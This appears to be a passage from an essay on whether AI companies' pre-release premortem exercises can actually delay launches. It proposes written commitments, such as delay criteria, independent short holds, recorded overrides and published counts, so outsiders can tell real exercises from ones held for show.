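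Employees might have grounds to doubt that a company will act on what an exercise turns up. Public Citizen, one of the groups behind the November lawsuit, makes a similar charge about the industry's public warnings. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses companies of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Neither complaint is about premortems, and both organisations campaign against the companies.

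Most releases probably ought to go ahead, so a premortem that leads to small changes and an on-time launch may have worked well. A leader who has largely decided to launch may still sincerely want to find the persistent logins and fix them. Even an exercise held for show can have effects, because it leaves a list that employees, evaluators or a court may later ask about. Because of that risk, a leader who wanted only protection from blame would be better off holding no exercise or keeping no record of it.

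What matters is whether anything people said could have changed the decision. Outsiders can't read a product lead's mind, but they can look at what the company committed itself to in writing before the session:

- The team holds the premortem before the company announces a launch date.
- The plan names the findings that would delay the release, such as evidence that more than one test task in a hundred appeared in the training data.
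- Every serious concern gets an owner and a written answer by a fixed date, and the release waits until the answer arrives.
- Someone who doesn't report to the product lead can delay the release for a few days while a colleague checks a concern.
- An executive who overrides that person writes down the reason and sends it to the board and any embedded evaluator.
- The company publishes how many exercises it held, how many serious concerns they produced and how many releases it delayed or changed as a result.

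The limit of a few days also addresses another of Miller and Rosenblum's worries, that people will use the exercise to delay a plan they dislike. If the days are counted from the first objection, an opponent of the refund agent could delay it until Thursday but could not stop it by raising one doubt after another.

Published counts of exercises and delays would make it harder over time for a company to use the exercises as cover. Suppose one release in ten should be delayed, and a sincere process always catches it. Ten exercises in a row without a delay would be unremarkable, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Forty in a row would have a probability of only 1.5 per cent. A company with that record either builds unusually safe products or holds exercises that can't stop a launch, and its embedded evaluators would be well placed to find out which.
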